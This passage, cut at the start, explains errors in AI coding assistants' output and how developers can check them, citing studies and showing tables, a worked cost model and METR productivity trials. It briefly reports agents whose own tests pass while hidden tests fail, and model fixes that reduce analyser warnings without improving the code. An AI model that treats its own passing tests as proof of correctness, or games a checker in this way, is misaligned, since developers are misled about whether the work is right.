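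The new facts make such a page useful, but a reader can't check them against the official documentation. Before the system accepts a fact, it uses GPT-4o to check that the post supports it. This check guards against facts the model has invented, and removing it lowered accuracy by 3.7%. But it doesn't test whether the post is right, and Stack Overflow's users rarely update obsolete answers. When a small open model replaced GPT-4o, 15.1% of the facts were wrong.

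Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development*, tested several methods of generating documentation for 12 established Python projects. All the methods had shortcomings, but a coding agent's rate of solving reported problems rose by 20% when it used the best method's documentation. A model's mistakes can therefore get into documentation that is helpful on balance, and its helpfulness probably makes readers less inclined to doubt it.

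### Does the next model learn the mistake?

If the download route appears in enough public code and tutorials, a later model may learn it as the normal way to send a file. This step is the most worrying, but it has the weakest evidence.

Churilov's 104 shared names are the closest thing to evidence. He suggests that the models may have learned them from the same public tutorials and posts, where writers often call a package by an informal name, or that the models may have stretched a naming convention too far. For example, the web framework Ember has modules with names like `@ember/service`, which look like installable packages but come only as part of Ember's main package. He can't tell which explanation is right. Neither requires AI-written text, since people have always used informal names.

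To demonstrate the whole loop, somebody would have to trace one error from a model's answer into public text, and then into the answers of a model trained on that text. The `react-codeshift` case covers the first half. The package name now appears in hundreds of repositories, so in training data that included them it would appear far more often than the names of many real packages. Whether any model has learned the name that way is conjecture.

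There is also a reason to doubt that the loop is strong so far. Between 2024 and 2026 the amount of AI-written code online grew enormously, but the better commercial models didn't invent noticeably more packages in answer to the same prompts. If many of their own mistakes were ending up in their training data, one might expect a rise. This argument is weak because better training could be hiding the effect and the two studies counted packages differently.

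### Agents also repair old errors

Language models can remove mistakes as well as add them, including mistakes made by people. When Cognition prepared FrontierCode 2.0, its reviewers and automated audits rechecked changes that maintainers had already merged, and often found subtle cases that the code handled badly. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the change that the project accepted. Some of the differences may be matters of design, but a fair number of faults seem to get through careful human review as well. In one audit, an agent found a security hole in a project's existing code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers after a person confirmed it.

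Agents may be particularly useful for replacing outdated calls, which developers often leave in place because the work is tedious. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A migration moves a project to a new version, library or language, which requires replacing old calls. However, Anthropic is describing its own model and gives no count of the errors removed or added.

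Repairs can also introduce errors. Mehta's agents often edited code that was already correct, and a repair can change more than its author intends. Liu and colleagues describe a program for managing network proxies in which Copilot had written a command that could let an attacker add their own commands if user input ever reached it. A later commit, also made with Copilot's help, removed this vulnerability. But the published "before" line runs `systemctl stop`, which halts a service immediately, while the "after" line runs `systemctl disable`, which only keeps it from starting at the next boot. These may be neighbouring lines rather than an exact pair. If they are a pair, the repair changed what the program does, and the commit message mentions only security.

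## How should a developer check an answer?

The Flask route in the last section passed its test, and the lookalike package `pil` installs without an error. Neither the test nor the installation could have exposed the mistake. The table pairs each kind of mistake with the easiest check likely to reveal it.

| Mistake | Cheapest useful check | What the check can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Invented name or outdated call | Look it up in the reference for the installed version | Whether the function suits the job |
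| Invented package | Find the publisher and release history before installing | Whether a genuine package contains harmful code |
| Missing import or wrong path | Compile, type-check or run the import lines | Anything about behaviour |
| Parameter that a web service ignores | Send a nonsense value and see whether the results change | Whether a valid value means what the developer thinks |
| Wrong claim about behaviour | Run a small example with a known answer | What happens with other data |
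| Omitted step | Test the result the user should see | Requirements that nobody has thought of |

### Looking things up

The best reference is the copy of the library on the developer's machine, because that is the code that will run. In Python, `pip show flask` prints the installed version, and `help(flask.send_file)` prints the function's parameters and documentation from that copy. On Flask 3.1 the parameters include `download_name` but not `save_as`, so a developer can reject the invented parameter in seconds. They also include `as_attachment=False`, and a developer who reads the whole list may look up that setting and find the missing step as well.

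A look-up can't show that a function is the right one. It would confirm that NumPy's `abs` exists, although the program in the earlier example needed the length of a vector. Some functions also accept any named setting and pass it to other code, so their parameter lists don't show which settings work.

A developer should check a package before installing it, because installation can run its code. The safest starting point is the install command in the framework's documentation. If the model suggests a package that the documentation doesn't mention, the registry page usually shows who publishes it, when it first appeared and where its source code is. A package that is a month old, with one release and no link to a known project, is suspicious. A high download count is weak evidence that a package is safe, as Lanyado's test package showed. None of these checks help if an attacker has taken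 over a genuine publisher's account.

When a model cites a source, the developer should open the source and search it for the exact name used in the answer. The page may be real but cover another version, or not mention the function at all. It may support the answer but be out of date, like the Flask tutorial that recommends `before_first_request`.

### What software can catch without running the code

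Static analysis tools examine code without running it. In April 2026, Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested two common ones for Python, Mypy and Pyright, on programs from GPT-4, Claude 3 and four weaker models. They report that such tools detected 16% to 70% of all errors and 14% to 85% of library hallucinations, a term they use broadly.

The results depended heavily on the tasks. Pyright flagged 62% of GPT-4's faulty programs on DS-1000, which uses 7 libraries, but only 20% on BigCodeBench, which uses 139. Of the GPT-4 programs it flagged, half on DS-1000 and two-thirds on BigCodeBench were false alarms.

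A tool can also flag a faulty program for the wrong reason. The researchers manually checked about 600 hallucinations, 200 from each benchmark, to see how often this happened and to judge how many a better analyser could plausibly catch.

| Benchmark | Flagged by Mypy or Pyright | Flagged for the right reason | Within reach of a better analyser |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
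| Odex | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The last column is the upper limit, and it applies only to library hallucinations. Some of them depend on data that isn't available to the analyser, such as a data column that mixes numbers and text. Others weren't really the model's fault, since more than a quarter of the failures on Odex and BigCodeBench came from requests that didn't make clear what the output should look like.

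Models often can't repair an error even after a checker has found it. The researchers gave o3-mini the programs that had failed, along with Pyright's output. The published percentages imply that about 23% of GPT-4's failed DS-1000 programs ran after o3-mini's repair, but only about 4% gave the right result. On Odex the figures were 26% and 19%, and on BigCodeBench 4% and less than 1%. With only the ordinary error message, o3-mini did better on DS-1000 and BigCodeBench and about as well on Odex, so Pyright's output added nothing useful.

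Current models would surely repair more. The upper limit should stay accurate for longer, because it depends mostly on what an analyser can detect in Python code, though newer models make a different mix of mistakes.

*Hallucination Inspector*, also from April 2026, compares the names in a program with the framework's documentation. The tool builds a list of every public class, constant and method from the specification that comes with Android's development kit, then looks up each name in the model's code. For a chain of calls, it works out the type of object at each step, so it can detect a real method called on the wrong class.

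Researchers had two open models, Qwen2.5 and Codestral, update 51 short pieces of Android code that contained outdated calls. The prompt named the new method. In one example, the old call set a media player's type of sound with a single number, while its replacement needs an `AudioAttributes` object that the code builds in several steps. A model called the right new method but invented a constant, `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, and used a method from another class to build the object.

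| | Qwen2.5 | Codestral |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty updates, out of 51 | 32 | 36 |
| Faulty updates with invented names | 26 | 21 |
| Share of these that the tool found | 73% | 90% |
| Share of these that GPT-5 mini found | 67% | 56% |

The tool raised no false alarms, whereas a third to a half of GPT-5 mini's alarms were wrong. But the tool found only 59% of Qwen2.5's faulty updates and 53% of Codestral's, about 19 from each model. It missed the rest, some of which used real names wrongly. All these percentages are rough because there were so few examples.

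A compiler would have rejected both mistakes in the audio example. Unlike a compiler, *Hallucination Inspector* doesn't need a complete project, so it can check the fragments that developers usually get from a chat window. The same experiment also shows that looking right is weak evidence that code is correct. On CodeBLEU, a standard measure of similarity to a correct solution, Qwen2.5's updates with invented names had a median score of 0.84, and the rest had a median of 0.83.

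### Running a small example

A developer can check a claim about a function's behaviour by running the function alone on data with a known answer. For `abs`, that means a vector of known length, and for `SimpleImputer` it means a table with an empty column.

The download link needs a test of what the visitor gets. Clicking it in a browser is enough, or the developer can add one line to the earlier test:

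```
assert response.headers["Content-Disposition"].startswith("attachment")
```

This line fails until the route includes `as_attachment=True`. It also helps to test what happens when the report doesn't exist yet, since a model's answer to "let visitors download a report" may well work only if the report exists.

For a web service, the developer can send a filter value that can't be valid, such as a company size of `banana`. If the number of results is the same as with no filter, the service ignores values it doesn't recognise, so a success code doesn't show that a filter value is valid.

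A small example should run in the project's own environment, because a fresh installation with newer libraries can give misleading results. Even there, the example leaves out the rest of the project, which is how the Unreal health bar could work for one player and fail for the others. More tests help, but as *Building to the Test* (2026) points out, a test suite only samples a program's behaviour.

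### What a compile-and-fix loop adds

A coding agent automates several of these checks. *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (2026) describes a typical loop, in which a model writes a small program that scans Android code for mistakes. Software compiles the program and runs its tests. If something fails, the model receives any compiler errors and failed-test messages and tries again, until the program passes or the attempts run out. Without the loop, most failures were programs that did not compile, a problem the loop reports to the model.

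The gains from repeated correction shrink quickly, though. In *VisCoder* (2025), models had three chances to correct programs that draw charts. The first correction usually helped most, and some programs from GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, still didn't run after the third. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) adds that pointing out an error helps little without context for resolving it. So if a second attempt at the same error fails, a developer will probably get further by looking up the function than by pasting the error message again.

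Code can also compile because it does very little, as in the nearly empty Unity scenes that Liu and Tatar describe, so a loop that checks only whether the code compiles may stop too soon.

Agents usually write and run their own tests too, but these are weaker evidence than they seem. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 73 features to build in two to ten stages. Each agent kept extending its own code and never saw the hidden tests that decided whether a stage had succeeded. The agents finished 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so a pass on the agent's own tests was almost no evidence that the work was right.

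In 94.9% of cases, agents that failed a stage never noticed the error later. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 83.6% of first stages but completed only 49.3% of whole features. These stages are much larger than a typical chat answer, with a median of 426 changed lines in the human solution, so the failure rates don't apply to a short piece of Flask code, though the weakness of the agents' own tests probably does.

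Feeding an analyser's warnings back to a model can reduce the number of warnings without improving the code. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies and re-ran ten techniques on four models. Analyser feedback reduced warnings, but a model acting as judge rated the resulting code lower. On one set of short problems, the share of correct programs also fell by up to 9.94 percentage points. There was no such fall on newer contest problems, so the harm to correctness is uncertain.

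### Telling the agent what to check

Agents are much better at fixing a bug that somebody has described than at foreseeing one. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses 212 tasks built from pairs of real pull requests, the second of which fixed a bug introduced by the first. In one case, a contributor changed how Pytest, a Python testing tool, recognises a virtual environment (a separate Python installation for one project). The new code looked for a standard marker file that Conda, a popular tool for creating such environments, didn't create. Within 23 days, users were reporting that Pytest was running tests from other people's packages.

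Eleven models attempted the first pull request in each pair with no hint of the later defect. On average they completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% while also avoiding the defect. When told what the defect was, they resolved 91.2%. In 129 of the 212 cases, the defect silently produced a wrong result.

The researchers chose changes in which a human contributor had made a mistake that reviewers missed, so 14.8% isn't a general success rate. But the difference between 14.8% and 91.2% suggests that a developer's effort is best spent on stating the required behaviour. An agent given the instruction "the browser must save the file, not show it" will almost certainly set `as_attachment=True`. That sentence takes a few seconds to write, although the developer first has to know that browsers can do either.

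### Why the same model's tests are weaker evidence

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, compared two ways of asking a model for tests. They gave short Python problems to five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and kept the solutions that ran but gave wrong results. They then asked for tests, either in the conversation that contained the faulty code or in a new one with only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution.

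Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. The researchers deliberately chose faults that few existing tests expose, so both figures would be higher for ordinary mistakes. The difference held for all five models, and asking them to reason first or to verify their own tests didn't remove it.

The weaker tests looked just as thorough. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote more tests when it could see the faulty code (4,727 compared with 4,374), and both sets ran about 97% of the program's lines. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) similarly reports that when models write tests from faulty code, the share of the code that the tests run is only weakly related to whether they find the fault.

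Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, show how buggy code misleads a model. In one example, a Java method should treat two pieces of text as equal if they have the same contents, but it returned false when one was an ordinary string and the other a `StringBuilder`, a different Java type for text. A model that saw this code wrote a test that expected false, so the test would fail if someone later fixed the method.

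They used 318 methods with real faults and compared tests written from the faulty and the corrected versions.

| Tests written from | Tests that approve the fault | Tests that detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| The corrected code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| A description that a model wrote from the faulty code | 2.69% | 4.50% |

Developers don't have the corrected code when they need the tests, so the third row shows the practical option. There, the models first described what the method seemed meant to do, then wrote tests from that description without seeing the code. On average, this raised the number of methods with a detected fault from 45 to 73 out of 318. Giving the models both the description and the code helped much less.

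A developer can do the same by opening a new chat, giving it only the requirement, and asking for tests. But a person still needs to check the expected results, as *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) concludes. Frameworks add a difficulty that these experiments avoided, because the task descriptions mostly stated what the code should do. If the model lacks the information that Flask shows text files in a browser tab by default, a new chat will lack it too, and the developer has to get the expected result from the documentation or by trying the link.

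### What a check is worth

Whether a check saves time depends on how often answers are wrong, what share of the errors the check catches, and how long an error takes to fix if it is found late. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of answers contain an error, and that a check takes 3 minutes and catches 90% of the errors. Suppose also that an error takes 5 minutes to fix if caught early and 60 minutes if found late.

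Without the check, the expected cost per answer is 0.20 × 60 = 12 minutes. With it, the cost is

$$3 + 0.20 \times (0.90 \times 5 + 0.10 \times 60) = 5.1 \text{ minutes}$$

If *c* is the time the check takes, *d* the share of errors it catches, *E* the cost of an early fix and *L* the cost of a late one, checking pays when the error rate is above

$$p = \frac{c}{d\,(L - E)} = \frac{3}{0.90 \times 55} \approx 6\%$$

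The cost of a late error changes this threshold more than anything else in the example:

| Cost of a late error | Checking pays above an error rate of |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 33% |
| 60 minutes | 6.1% |
| 4 hours | 1.4% |
| 8 hours | 0.7% |

The first row applies to an invented function in code that the developer is about to run anyway. The error message appears within minutes, so spending 3 minutes looking the function up separately is rarely worth it. The lower rows apply to silent errors, which may surface after release and take up other people's time. Patel and colleagues found that the 947 bugs fixed in Django, a Python web framework, over five years involved a median of four people each.

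A quick check can be worthwhile even if it misses many errors. If a late error still takes up an hour, a 15-second check that catches half the errors saves time overall when more than about 0.9% of answers are wrong. False alarms raise the threshold. If the 3-minute check also flagged 10% of the correct answers, and each false alarm took 5 minutes to clear up, its threshold would rise from 6% to 7%.

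In the earlier example, an answer with ten details, each 97% likely to be right, had an error rate between 3% and 26%. If an error found late takes up an hour, checking every such answer may or may not save time. If it takes up four hours, checking saves time across the whole range.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

Developers often ask a model to save time, but checking its answers could take up all the time saved. The best-known evidence for this worry is a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with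 Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

By these figures, a task that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and about 11 of those minutes went on reviewing and cleaning up. Without that work the task would still have taken about 108 minutes, so checking explains only part of the slowdown. These are rough estimates, since the 9% comes from a sample of recorded tasks. Developers who skipped the review would also presumably have lost some of the saved time later.

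The result is also out of date. METR (2026) ran a second trial from August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect.

METR considers even these results unreliable, mainly because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger.

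Larger studies have found more favourable results, but they measure different things. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a randomised trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company found an average gain of 26%, mostly among junior developers. Becker and colleagues caution that field experiments often count output, such as pull requests, which can rise when developers split the same work into smaller pieces.

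*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI assistants and found that reported effects on time were almost always positive. Across all productivity measures, 71% of results based on developers' perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measurements. Developers often criticised the tools' accuracy even when they reported working faster.

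Checking contributed to a loss of time for experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew well, but this evidence doesn't show that checking generally cancels the time saved. Someone asking about an unfamiliar framework needs longer to check an answer, but would also need longer to work it out from the documentation. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large savings in unfamiliar code. Neither METR trial varied how much the developers checked, so they can't show how much checking is best.

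Developers who want to know whether AI saves them time should measure it, since those in the first trial were wrong even about whether it sped them up or slowed them down. Timing a few dozen similar tasks, and flipping a coin to decide which ones to do with AI, would tell them more than their own impression. They should include the time they later spend fixing errors they missed.
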